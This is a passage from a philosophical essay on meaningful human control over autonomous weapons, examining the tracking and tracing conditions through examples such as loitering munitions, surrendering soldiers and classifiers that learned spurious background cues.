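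Harry Frankfurt had made a similar argument in 1969. In his example, Black wants Jones to shoot Smith and secretly stands ready to manipulate Jones if he wavers. Jones shoots Smith without any prompting, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Philosophers still dispute this, and some reply that Jones kept the ability to do otherwise and that Black would only have prevented him from using it.

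Suppose the learner had a good reason to go straight on, because children were playing in the road to the right. With that instructor beside her, the car would turn right anyway. Fischer and Ravizza therefore examine only the process that actually produced the turn, which they call the mechanism. Here, the mechanism is the learner watching the road and deciding where to go. If she would go straight on when the children were there and the instructor was not in the car, her mechanism responds to reasons. We use an imagined case to identify a property of the real process, just as we call a glass on a shelf fragile because it would break if dropped.

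If the mechanism had to respond to every good reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible, because they all ignore a good reason. But if any response to any reason were enough, someone with an insane pattern of responses would qualify. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the mechanism to be "moderately" reasons-responsive. Cyr describes the two parts of their definition in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?* The mechanism must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern that includes some moral reasons. There must also be at least one possible situation in which the mechanism recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and the person acts on that reason.

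The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* explains this with the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz and would not stop for $100. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, her responses would make no sense. If she would stop for $1,000 or any larger sum, and for other incentives of similar weight, her responses form a sane pattern. She can then be responsible for dancing on even after she hears that her mother has been badly hurt and recognises that she ought to go and help.

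Guidance control has another half, which requires the mechanism to be the person's own and so rules out brainwashing.

### Knowing and tracking

Robert Nozick wanted to explain why a belief can be true and well founded without being knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the problem with an adapted example about tennis. You are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal, and you go to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows the previous year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, switch off and conclude that he is the champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but it was not knowledge.

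On Nozick's account, a person knows a proposition P only if four conditions hold:

1. P is true.
2. She believes P.
3. If P were not true, she would not believe it.
4. If P were true, she would believe it.

The tennis viewer fails the third condition because the viewer would have believed that Federer had won even if Federer had lost after the rain. The fourth condition adds to the first two by covering circumstances slightly different from the actual ones in which P is still true. A belief fails this condition if the person would not have held it in slightly worse light.

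The last two conditions are subjunctive conditionals, statements about what would happen if something were the case. In elementary logic, an "if ... then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. In that sense, "if there is an ambulance on the road, the munition holds its fire" is true of any munition on any day without ambulances. The subjunctive version is much harder to satisfy, because the munition would have to hold its fire if an ambulance did come. A clean record from a campaign in which no ambulance crossed the search area is no evidence that it would do so.

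Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to equipment. A surveillance system tracks whether children are at a target when it would report them if they were there and would not if they were absent. The system may work with probabilities, as long as it is reliable enough for the purpose.

The tracking condition requires a weapon to track both the facts and the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to act on those reasons. If the reasons were different, the weapon's behaviour would be different too. The weapon must also be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, so an army that cannot check how its weapon responds cannot claim to have met the condition.

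### Soldiers who surrender

Suppose that in the second hour of its search, the commander's loitering munition finds an armoured carrier on the road. The soldiers inside have stopped, opened the hatches and hung out a white sheet. The law of war forbids attacking them, and the commander, who wanted to halt an advance, does not want to kill soldiers who have surrendered. Whether the system tracks her reason to spare them depends on how the munition works.

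If the munition's target profile contains only the carrier's outline and engine heat, the white sheet changes neither reading, and the munition dives as it would have without the sheet. Because it fails to track this fact, it cannot track the moral reason that depends on it.

A better munition might use a camera and software to recognise surrender, and even log it, but have no programming that makes it call off its dive in response. It would then detect the surrender without responding to it as a reason not to attack. Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, which bombs soldiers even though it has recognised that they are surrendering, fails in the same way.

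A third munition recognises the surrender and turns away, but would have attacked if the soldiers had still been fighting. Only this one satisfies both requirements, at least with respect to surrender. It matters that the munition would otherwise have attacked, because one that never attacked anything would also spare the soldiers.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count operators and their equipment as part of the system, so the crude munition might be acceptable as part of a better system. If it sent the commander a clear picture and left her time to abort, she could respond to the moral reasons that it cannot. They also suggest changing the surroundings. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road where it never meets any. An army could confine the munition to an area without farms. That would protect tractor drivers more than it would protect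 surrendering soldiers, because soldiers can surrender wherever there is fighting.

In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that existing robots could not meet the double requirement. They concluded that a weapon that starts attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. They based this on the assessments of critics such as Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey rather than on tests, and they left open the possibility that later weapons might meet the requirement.

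### How causal control can survive without tracking

The commander has the same causal control over all three munitions. Each flies only if she launches it, and she can recall each until the final dive. But only one of them would respond to the reason she regards as decisive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that does not track reasons to a person acting under a drug or a phobia. They treat the weapon as part of the process through which the commander acts, following the view of some philosophers of mind that a person's thinking can extend into the tools she uses. An agoraphobic may see a reason to go out and help someone but be unable to bring himself to do it. Similarly, the commander would accept surrender as a reason not to strike, but once the crude munition is searching, this makes no difference unless she learns of the surrender in time. In both cases, the person's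 mind causes what happens, but the result does not respond to the reasons that the person recognises.

The comparison is less useful for judging blame, because the commander chose to launch this munition and may have known its limits, whereas the agoraphobic did not choose his phobia. She could be as blameworthy as someone who takes a drug knowing it will make him violent. But even if she were, the strike would still have lacked meaningful human control, and blaming her would not help the soldiers in the carrier.

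### Accuracy is not tracking

Armies usually judge recognition software by how often it is right, which can mislead. In an example with invented numbers, engineers train a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, to tell armoured carriers from tractors. In nearly all their photographs, the carriers stand on bare mud and the tractors in green fields. The classifier is right in 98 of 100 ordinary test scenes, but in only 40 of 100 when the engineers swap the backgrounds.

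Random guessing would score about 50. A classifier that ignored the background would do about equally well in both tests, and one that used only the background would get almost every reversed scene wrong. This classifier evidently uses some information about the vehicles but relies heavily on the mud.

Its overall accuracy therefore depends on the share of reversed scenes, *r*, and equals 0.98 × (1 − *r*) + 0.40 × *r*. The table compares this classifier with a second invented one that is right in 90 of 100 scenes whatever the background.

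| Share of scenes with the background reversed | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 90% |
| 5% | 95.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 69% | 90% |
| All | 40% | 90% |

An army that tested both on ordinary scenes would buy the first. The second becomes more accurate than the first once about 14% of scenes are reversed, which might happen after a wet month or when the enemy starts parking its carriers in fields.

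The problem affects individual correct answers as well as the average. When the first classifier correctly labelled a tractor in a green field, it would probably have given a carrier in the same field the same label. Its answer was right in the same way as the tennis viewer's belief. Accuracy measures how many answers were correct in the scenes that came up, while tracking depends on what the answers would have been if the vehicle had been different. Testers can use accuracy as evidence of tracking if they vary the vehicle and the background separately, but they first have to suspect that the background matters.

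Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the point with a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained this bad classifier on purpose for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), to find out whether people would notice, though the retelling reads as if the flaw arose by itself. They chose the 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

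They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Ten students said they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The researchers then used a method called LIME to estimate which parts of each image had most influenced the answer, and showed the students the results. After that, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

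*LIMEtree* (2020) casts doubt on the importance that LIME gave to snow in the husky photograph. LIME can test a patch of an image by filling it with its average colour, but a patch of snow still looks like snow after this. The explanations should therefore be treated with caution, but the classifier's predictions on the 60 further pictures are separate evidence that it relied on the background.

Because the researchers planted the flaw, the experiment shows that a classifier can track the wrong property and that trained people can miss it, but not how often this happens. Another test by Ribeiro and colleagues is better evidence of the danger, because they did not have to create the flaw. They trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old collection of internet discussions. It was right 94.0% of the time on messages from the same collection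 but only 57.3% of the time on a new set of web pages, split evenly between the two subjects so that guessing would score 50%. The collection contained giveaways such as message headers and the names of frequent authors. When the researchers removed many of these, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the old collection but rose to 69.0% on the new pages, so anyone who chose by the original test score would have picked the classifier that was less accurate on the new pages.

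These classifiers were simple and unrelated to weapons, so the size of the drop does not show how military software would perform. But an army faces the same problem whenever it trains software on pictures from one place and uses it in another.

### How much responsiveness is enough?

No soldier responds to every good reason, so we cannot require a weapon to. Fischer and Ravizza's "moderate" standard requires far less action, since a person need only act on a sufficient reason in one possible situation. They argue that this one case shows a general ability to act on any reason she recognises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics doubt this even for people. An addict who would put down the drug only to escape immediate death seems able to respond to very strong reasons but no others.

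The standard is too low for weapons. It suits people because we want to be able to blame someone who, like Matilda, recognises a reason and ignores it. But a munition that recognises surrender every time and turns away only once in a hundred times would not reassure anyone. When the purpose is to protect people from unreasonable risk, it matters how the weapon will actually respond.

The requirement of a sane pattern transfers better. A munition that spares white ambulances with a red cross but strikes green ones with the same cross has a gap like Matilda's at $1,001. This suggests that the software is relying on the paint color, even if green ambulances are so rare that striking them hardly affects its score.

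Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a "sufficient" degree of responsiveness and say that it depends on the setting. A robot in a hospital should respond to signs of distress more readily than one in a shop. They give no figure, and a single figure would not be enough because it would not distinguish between kinds of mistake. The second classifier in the example is wrong in 10 scenes out of 100, but that rate does not show how often it mistakes tractors for carriers, which endangers farmers, or carriers for tractors, which lets carriers through. Engineers can often reduce the first kind of mistake by accepting more of the second. How far they should go is a moral choice about how much risk to impose on farmers to stop carriers.

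Applying the tracking condition also requires deciding which possibilities to consider. The relevant ones are situations that could easily arise where an army uses the weapon. A munition built to sink warships might also attack a tractor, but this doesn't matter if it is only used in the middle of the ocean. Limits on area and time, which the ICRC wants for legal reasons, therefore make the condition easier to meet, because fewer things can easily happen in a small area within ten minutes than in a valley within two hours. But someone has to estimate what could easily happen, and the commander may be wrong about whether ambulances use a road in the area.

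### Reasons for acting and good reasons

Herman Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous between two senses of "reason". A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is the consideration for which a person actually acts, and on a common view it consists of a belief and a desire. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative reason. She could also go wrong by failing to see that rain is a reason to take one.

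The two senses of "reasons" can require opposite behaviour from a weapon. Suppose a commander believes that the vehicles on the road are enemy armour, but they are lorries full of refugees. Her motivating reasons favour a strike, while the normative reasons are overwhelmingly against it. A weapon that tracked her motivating reasons would attack the refugees, and one that tracked the normative reasons would not.

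Writers on meaningful human control have often described the reasons a system should track as intentions, plans or goals, which are motives. Veluwenkamp argues that this cannot be right if the account rests on theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. A drug addict reliably acts on her motives, since she wants the drug, believes it will give her a high, and takes it. She lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons to stop. By the same logic, a weapon under meaningful human control would have to respond to good reasons, whatever its user wants or believes.

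Requiring a weapon to respond to the normative reasons that prevail fits the purpose of guarding against unreasonable risk. It fits less well with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's concession that a commander with unlawful aims can have meaningful control over her weapon. Such a weapon is also harder to build than one that follows its commander's intentions. Engineers can ask a commander what she intends, but people disagree about how much expected harm to civilians makes an attack excessive, and so about which normative reasons prevail.

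Veluwenkamp also argues that tracking may not identify who is responsible for a failure. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, which means that if a fact gives one person a reason, it gives everyone in the same circumstances that reason. The refugees' lives would then give the same reason to the commander, the engineer and the minister, so we could not determine which of them was responsible from the munition's failure to respond to that reason by itself. But some defenders of the account have used tracking to identify who is responsible for a system, holding that it is the person whose reasons the system follows.

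He sees three possible solutions. Defenders could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would make their account unacceptable to many consequentialists. They could choose motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would lose the support of theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only the tracing condition for that, which requires someone who understands the system and their responsibility for it. He prefers the last option, which has the advantage of clearly separating the two conditions. Tracking would then concern whether the weapon behaves acceptably, and tracing would concern who answers for it.

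### Near and distant reasons

Even a commander who makes no mistakes has many reasons at once. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a scale from near to distant. In their example, a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She is leaving it because she plans to go home. She wants an early night, because she hopes to do well at work. The nearer reasons tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action, though Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not define the scale exactly.

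The commander's nearest reason is to destroy armoured vehicles on a certain road within two hours. She wants to do that to halt the enemy's advance, and she wants to halt the advance to protect a town behind her lines. Her more distant reason is to help end the war on acceptable terms.

A weapon can follow the near reason while working against the distant ones. Suppose that after an hour the enemy turns back, or the two governments agree a ceasefire. The munition still finds armour on the road and dives, as instructed. A human crew sent on the same task might hear the news and go home. Better sensors would not help, because nothing about the vehicle has changed. The munition would need a message from someone who knew about the ceasefire, or a time limit short enough that the commander's wider reasons were unlikely to change before it ran out.

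Veluwenkamp points out that motives and good reasons both occur at every distance, so near reasons should not be equated with motives, or distant ones with good reasons. The commander can be wrong about the vehicle in front of the munition or about whether stopping this column will protect the town.

### Is covariation control?

Tracking is a kind of covariation, because the weapon's behaviour varies with human moral reasons. But two things can vary together without either controlling the other. Suppose an army has an air-defence gun that reliably fires at bombers and spares airliners. The opposing commander also has good reason to want airliners spared. The gun's behaviour varies with the facts that give her this reason, so it tracks the reason, but she has no control over the gun.

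One reply is that tracking is only a necessary condition, and that the tracing condition connects the weapon to particular people. This is true, but the objection still applies to anyone who thinks tracking alone shows whose control a weapon is under. If normative reasons are facts that anybody may have to respect, every well-behaved weapon tracks the reasons of every decent person.

The theories behind the tracking condition support a stronger reply. In Fischer and Ravizza's account, the mechanism that responds to reasons also produces the action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury follows the temperature of the room because the room heats it. Both involve a causal connection, which their definition of tracking leaves out. If the definition included it, a weapon would be under human control only if it responded to good reasons because people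 had made it do so. They can do this long before the attack, for instance by writing the rules, training the software to recognise surrender, rejecting versions that fail testing, and choosing where to send the munition. Causal control is therefore still necessary, and tracking is a condition on what people use it to achieve.

The difference has practical consequences. Suppose a munition spares ambulances because of an accident in its training that nobody noticed. For now, people in ambulances are as safe from it as they would be from a munition designed to spare them. But the next software update might remove this behavior, and nobody would know to check that it was still there.

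## The tracing condition: someone must understand the weapon and answer for it

The tracing condition, the second half of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, requires that a weapon's behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands the weapon and knows that others may rightly hold her to account for what it does. A munition that spares ambulances only because of an unnoticed accident in its training is safe by luck, which is not enough to meet this condition.

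### Taking responsibility for how one decides

Someone may respond to reasons perfectly well and still not be responsible for what she does, because another person has brainwashed her into responding that way. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add an ownership condition to their theory of guidance control. The mechanism from which a person acts must be her own, and she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise the theory, this has three parts:

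- she sees that her decisions have effects in the world;
- she sees that other people may have moral reactions to her, such as blame, because of those effects;
- she bases both of these views on her evidence in an appropriate way.

Suppose a manager tosses a coin to decide which of two employees to dismiss. She knows that the coin is random and chooses to rely on it anyway, so she has to accept that others will hold her accountable for the result. The example helps in thinking about weapons because part of the decision process lies outside the manager's head.

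### Fault that lies in an earlier choice

Ethicists use the word "tracing" for assigning responsibility for an outcome based on an earlier choice. For example, a driver who is too drunk to react hits a cyclist. At that moment she cannot respond to reasons, so she lacks guidance control. But she was sober when she started drinking, and she knew she would be driving home and might cause an accident, so her responsibility for the collision traces back to her choice to drink.

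Tracing can also lead to someone other than the person who acted. If a stranger had secretly drugged the driver's tea, the stranger would be responsible for the collision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also mention the philosopher Frances Kamm's view of a dilemma in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner for execution and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Kamm traces responsibility to the captain, who left Jim with only terrible options.

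In the standard example, one person's bad driving traces back to the same person's drinking. An attack with an autonomous weapon involves many people, and also machines that interpret the situation for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to such cases by combining it with the ownership condition. Among all those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one person who meets both of these requirements:

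- **Understanding the system:** she understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have.
- **Understanding her own responsibility:** she understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of how the system affects the world and the role she plays in it.

This person need not operate the weapon. A tester who knows that a munition cannot recognise a red cross, and that she will have to answer for letting it enter service, could meet both requirements even if the commander who launches it has a manual that contains false information.

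The phrase "in a position to understand" makes the condition easier to meet, perhaps too easy. A commander who has an accurate manual but hasn't read it is in a position to understand her munition. If it destroys an ambulance, we can fairly blame her, because she could have learned that this might happen. But the people in the ambulance were no safer than if nobody had written the manual. If meaningful control is also meant to guard against unreasonable risk, someone must actually understand the weapon before launch.

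### When knowledge and responsibility are in different hands

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which two groups each meet half of the condition. The programmers know a weapon's limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders know these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it.

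Nobody in this case wishes any harm. Suppose the programmers know that the loitering munition cannot recognise surrender, but see no need to act on this because they assume that commanders will send it only where the enemy is still fighting. The commander believes that it will turn away when it detects a white sheet. If she knew otherwise, she would keep it away from soldiers who might surrender. Together, she and the programmers know enough to prevent the deaths, but the decision about where to send the munition can take account of its limits only if the person deciding knows about them.

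A single conversation might solve the problem, since a commander who learns about the limit would meet both requirements. Before the strike on the school in Minab, the people who reviewed the target may also have lacked knowledge they needed, though about the target rather than the weapon. They may never have seen the analyst's note that the site had changed.

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, there is arguably a responsibility gap when programmers and commanders misunderstand each other in this way. It is clearer that control has failed than that nobody is responsible.

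An inquiry could reasonably blame the programmers for not passing on a warning, or the defence ministry for not training its commanders. The programmers were also in a position to understand that people would ask why they had kept quiet, so on a literal reading they meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the case as an example of failure, but it is one only if someone must actually accept responsibility.

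### What a general would have to judge

How hard it is for a commander to meet the condition depends on how much she has to understand. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, has listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's summary, the list has six points:

- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compared with those of weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be in the area;
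- whether the weapon can comply with the law of war on this particular battlefield;
- whether the mission or the expected circumstances call for closer human supervision;
- whether the general or her staff will be able to deactivate the weapon immediately if necessary;
- how robust the software is, and whether the enemy could tamper with the weapon or take it over;
- how well the weapon's operators or monitors, if it has any, know the technology, the operation and the law.

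Saxon expects all this to add to the demands on the general's "already taxed mental capacity". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use his list to answer the suggestion that following NATO's existing targeting procedures will be enough to keep commanders in control of autonomous weapons. Requiring a general to judge these matters does not make her able to do so. They also cite concerns that people who depend on computers for their decisions may come to feel less responsible for the consequences. A general who felt this way could fail the second requirement even if she understood the weapon well.

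Hardly anyone is an expert in software security, sensors and the law of war at once, but generals already rely on lawyers, engineers and intelligence staff for things they could not investigate themselves. A commander mostly needs to know what her weapon cannot do, and one person could probably learn a page of such limits. For example, she has to know that the weapon may mistake an ambulance for an armoured carrier, but not which part of the software causes the mistake.

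It is much harder to know whether the page is complete. Testers may never have seen a battlefield like the one where the general wants to use the weapon, and an enemy who has found a way to take it over has good reason to keep this secret. If her staff are wrong about the weapon, the general can be wrong too, even if she understands everything they tell her.

### Checking before it is too late

A commander cannot start investigating all this when an enemy column is already on the road. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that people who use complex systems have a duty to check them in advance. His example is a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system that can steer it away from another aircraft. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to the system, but he can override it, for instance if the other pilot is obviously overriding hers.

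Before entering this working environment, the pilot should check whether it will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check it for him. If he doesn't, and later finds that the system prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check, much as the drunk driver's traces back to the drinking.

The pilot cannot take the aircraft apart, so he has to trust engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If he did what he could and they did not, responsibility for the collision may trace back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have their own duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

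For the commander with the loitering munition, the check might mean asking whether she will learn that an ambulance has entered the search area, how long her order to abort will take to reach the munition, and what the munition will do if the enemy jams the radio. She cannot answer these questions if the manufacturer keeps the test results secret, or if she has only seen demonstrations in which everything worked. Much of the responsibility for her ignorance then lies with the people who made the check impossible.

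### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote the philosopher Manuel Vargas on how widely his colleagues rely on tracing, but Vargas also criticizes it. He doubts that people making the earlier choice can usually foresee the harm it will lead to. The drunk driver is an easy case because everyone knows what drinking and driving can do.

Weapons provide harder cases. Suppose an engineer trains recognition software for use in a desert, using photographs taken in one. Ten years later, after she has changed jobs, another army installs the software in a munition and uses it over farmland, where it attacks a tractor. Her choice of photographs contributed to the farmer's death, but it seems unfair to trace responsibility back to her.

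One reply to Vargas is that people need to foresee only the kind of harm, not the details. The drunk driver does not need to know which cyclist she will hit. The engineer could have foreseen that software trained in one place might make mistakes in another, and could have written a warning. But foreseeing that something may go wrong cannot be enough, because everyone who works on weapons can foresee that, and the condition would be trivial.

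The tracing condition can accommodate Vargas's doubt because it requires someone to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects. If nobody could have foreseen what a weapon would do, the weapon fails the condition and is not under meaningful human control. His doubt is therefore a reason to expect that weapons will often fail the condition, even when an army can name everyone who designed and approved them. To meet it, an army would probably need people who keep their understanding of the weapon up to date, such as testers who retest the software whenever the army wants to use it somewhere new.

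### Is one informed person enough?

The requirement of "at least one" person seems very weak for a large organisation. If it is taken literally, a retired engineer could satisfy it for a weapon that a whole army uses, provided she understands the weapon and knows that people may blame her for what it does. She could not stop an attack and might not hear of it.

Large organisations also face what ethicists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it becomes unclear who is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, point out that many technologies influence one another, which makes it even harder to trace an outcome to a human decision. They want moral understanding from everyone who makes a morally significant decision about a system's design, deployment or use, and acknowledge that this may be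 more demanding than the 2018 condition.

This requirement may be too demanding if we treat it as all or nothing. A large weapons programme involves many such decisions, and one thoughtless contractor would be enough to put the weapon outside meaningful human control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues avoid this by treating their requirements as matters of degree. A more modest rule would require that somebody knows about each serious failure testers can foresee and has the power to do something about it. The retired engineer would not satisfy this rule, but a programme could satisfy it without making every contractor an expert on the whole weapon.

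### More than finding someone to blame

The tracing condition has to require more than its name suggests, which is that an investigator can work backwards from an accident to a person. If that were enough, a government could meet the condition by appointing a scapegoat, and civilians would be no safer.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that tracing is also meant to prevent accidents. They say it requires that some people along the chain always be "capable and motivated to take active steps" against unwanted outcomes. Expecting to answer for the munition's failures gives a programmer a reason to warn the commander about them and gives the commander a reason to ask.

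This reply goes further than their definition, which requires understanding but mentions neither the power to act nor the motivation. It is also hard to reconcile with one of their examples, in which a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They hold that she meets the tracing condition because she understands the weapon and is clearly culpable, but she has no wish to prevent the harm. The condition makes prevention more likely by ensuring that someone knows about the danger and can expect to be held to account, but that person may not care, or may lack the time or authority to do anything.

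### Turning the conditions into design requirements

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make both conditions usable for engineers. They propose four properties that a system should have:

1. It has explicit limits on where and how it should operate, including moral limits, and it stays within them.
2. The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's abilities.
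3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the machine does to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The moral limits build on a practice from the car industry, where manufacturers specify the roads and conditions in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify where it ought to drive. Similarly, a munition's moral limits might exclude towns, even if it can find armoured vehicles in a crowded one.

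A mismatch between how a person thinks a system works and how it actually works can be dangerous even when everyone is paying attention. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a driver who believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. The officer whose order set off the Patriot attack on the F-18 had similarly misunderstood what the system would do.

The requirement of ability and authority means that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The supervisor with four seconds to veto an air-defence gun has the authority to stop it but not the ability to tell whether she should, so a regulation that makes her responsible for its mistakes breaks this rule. The requirement also covers the power to act, which the 2018 definition leaves out.

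The links between people and machine run in both directions. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and after any outcome, investigators should be able to identify the decisions that led to it. This requires records of decisions about design, policy and use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that tracing fails without such records, even if everyone acted responsibly. That seems right if others must be able to check the tracing, although people can act carefully without leaving a record.

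Other proposals specifically address weapons. Umbrello, in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, adapts value sensitive design, a method in which designers identify the people a technology will affect and build their values into it from the start. He wants to combine this with attention to military planning, which already restricts what any weapon or soldier may do. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, begins with what the operator and commander know about the weapon and its surroundings, then covers the choice of weapon, control of the context, predictability and accountability.

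Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, prefers the term "oversight" because, she argues, "control" normally means being able to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody can do after launching an autonomous weapon. That is true of a munition whose radio link the enemy has jammed, but people supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons and can intervene. Her framework covers the technology, the people who work with it and the institutions that govern them, each before, during and after deployment. When she and two colleagues compared the framework with the Dutch armed forces' existing methods of controlling operations, they found two main gaps in how those methods would apply to autonomous weapons.

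The tracing condition requires someone to understand that others may hold her to account, but it does not require anyone to do so. Verdiesen wants to add institutions that can demand an explanation from her, judge it and impose consequences.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) makes the most general proposal, with nine principles for any autonomous system. To apply the tracing condition, designers map the chain of control from each person or organisation to the machine. They then assess how much influence each really has, check whether each has the necessary knowledge and ability, and address any gaps with training or licences. The map includes users, remote supervisors, manufacturers, regulators and society at large. Calvert criticises Kwik's framework for concentrating on the operator and leaving out most of the others. He also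 calls for redundant safeguards in case one fails.

Most of this is still a proposal. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed their properties by brainstorming and illustrate them with two imagined cases, an automated car and software that assesses job applicants. Calvert derived his principles from earlier literature and describes how a hospital might apply them to diagnostic software. Neither work reports a trial of whether the requirements help people understand a system better or prevent accidents. Calvert also describes a method from research on automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, but a high score is reassuring only if the method measures the right things.

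An army could test some of the requirements fairly easily. It could show commanders a series of scenes, ask what the munition would do in each, and compare their answers with what it does. Repeating the test after every software update would show whether their understanding was still current. It is harder to measure whether commanders accept responsibility, because they know which answer their superiors want to hear. Similar errors continued in tests of Patriot after the US Army had changed its training, which is a reason not to expect too much from training alone.

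## Whose values and interests count, and whether this is still control

A commander can fully understand her weapon, accept that she will answer for what it does, and still intend to kill people she has no right to kill. If the weapon responds to her reasons, it will then serve a bad purpose. Defenders of meaningful human control therefore have to explain whose reasons should count, and also why responsiveness to reasons counts as "control".

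### What control is for

People usually want control over weapons to protect lives, keep the law and ensure that someone can answer for an attack, rather than for its own sake. Causing an attack is not enough to achieve these aims, so a requirement of meaningful human control should demand the kind of control that serves them, which means the weapon has to respond to those aims.

All three aims can fail at once, as a variation on the button operator example shows. Suppose everyone at her base believes, on good evidence, that her button operates a training simulator. Because of a wiring fault nobody could reasonably have found, it launches a real missile, which destroys a school bus. She caused the children's deaths, but nothing protected them, nobody considered whether the target was lawful, and nobody can fairly be blamed.

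The conclusion is the easiest part to dispute. We want surgeons to have steady hands because we want patients to recover, but having steady hands doesn't include the patient's recovery. Someone could similarly use "control" only for the power to cause or prevent an attack, and treat knowledge, lawful targets and a person who answers for the result as separate requirements. The conclusion is more plausible because it requires responsiveness, not success. A surgeon who responds skilfully to every change in a patient's condition may still lose the patient, and an attack may go wrong even though the commander had her weapon under control.

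For someone drafting a treaty, it may matter little whether these demands are part of the meaning of "control" or are listed alongside it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, treat the whole phrase as a placeholder and derive its content from the ethical and legal concerns behind it. *The many meanings of meaningful human control* examines "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately and sets out the issues each word raises, without trying to settle what the phrase really means. Keeping the demands separate from control does create a risk that a government will promise control and neglect the other demands.

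### Design for values

Engineers need something more specific than a list of aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rely on design for values, an approach that developed from work on computing by Batya Friedman and others in the early 1990s. In *Values, Design and Information Technology*, van den Hoven calls it "the front loading of ethics". The ethical debate should begin while engineers can still change a machine, and should end in requirements they can build and test.

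Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, describe a hierarchy with three levels. For the loitering munition, part of it might look like this:

- **Value:** respect for soldiers who have stopped fighting.
- **Norm:** the munition must not attack a vehicle whose crew is surrendering.
- **Design requirement:** if the camera detects people leaving a stopped vehicle with raised hands, the munition breaks off its dive.

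A munition can meet this requirement without valuing anything, as long as its engineers understand why surrender matters and it behaves accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a machine to have a general capacity for moral understanding.

The design depends on how people interpret the value. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven give the example of a democratic social media platform. Engineers who think democracy is mainly about voting will build secure voting tools, while those who think it is mainly about contesting decisions will build ways to protest and get information.

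They find the same problem with control. Sparrow, as they read him, holds that a person controls an outcome only if she can causally influence it or could do so earlier. They think this rules out control over autonomous weapons, because nobody acts directly on such a weapon once it is running. But the commander could influence the strike when she decided to launch, so on this definition she would have control. Sparrow's conclusion depends on the stricter requirement that her orders determine what the weapon does.

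They contrast this with Himmelreich's "robust tracking control", which requires an order that would bring about the outcome in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome must not occur without that order. Engineers could then make an autonomous weapon controllable by making it respond dependably to orders. Despite its name, robust tracking control differs from the tracking condition, because a weapon could dependably follow every order even if all of them were wicked.

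### Whose reasons should a weapon follow?

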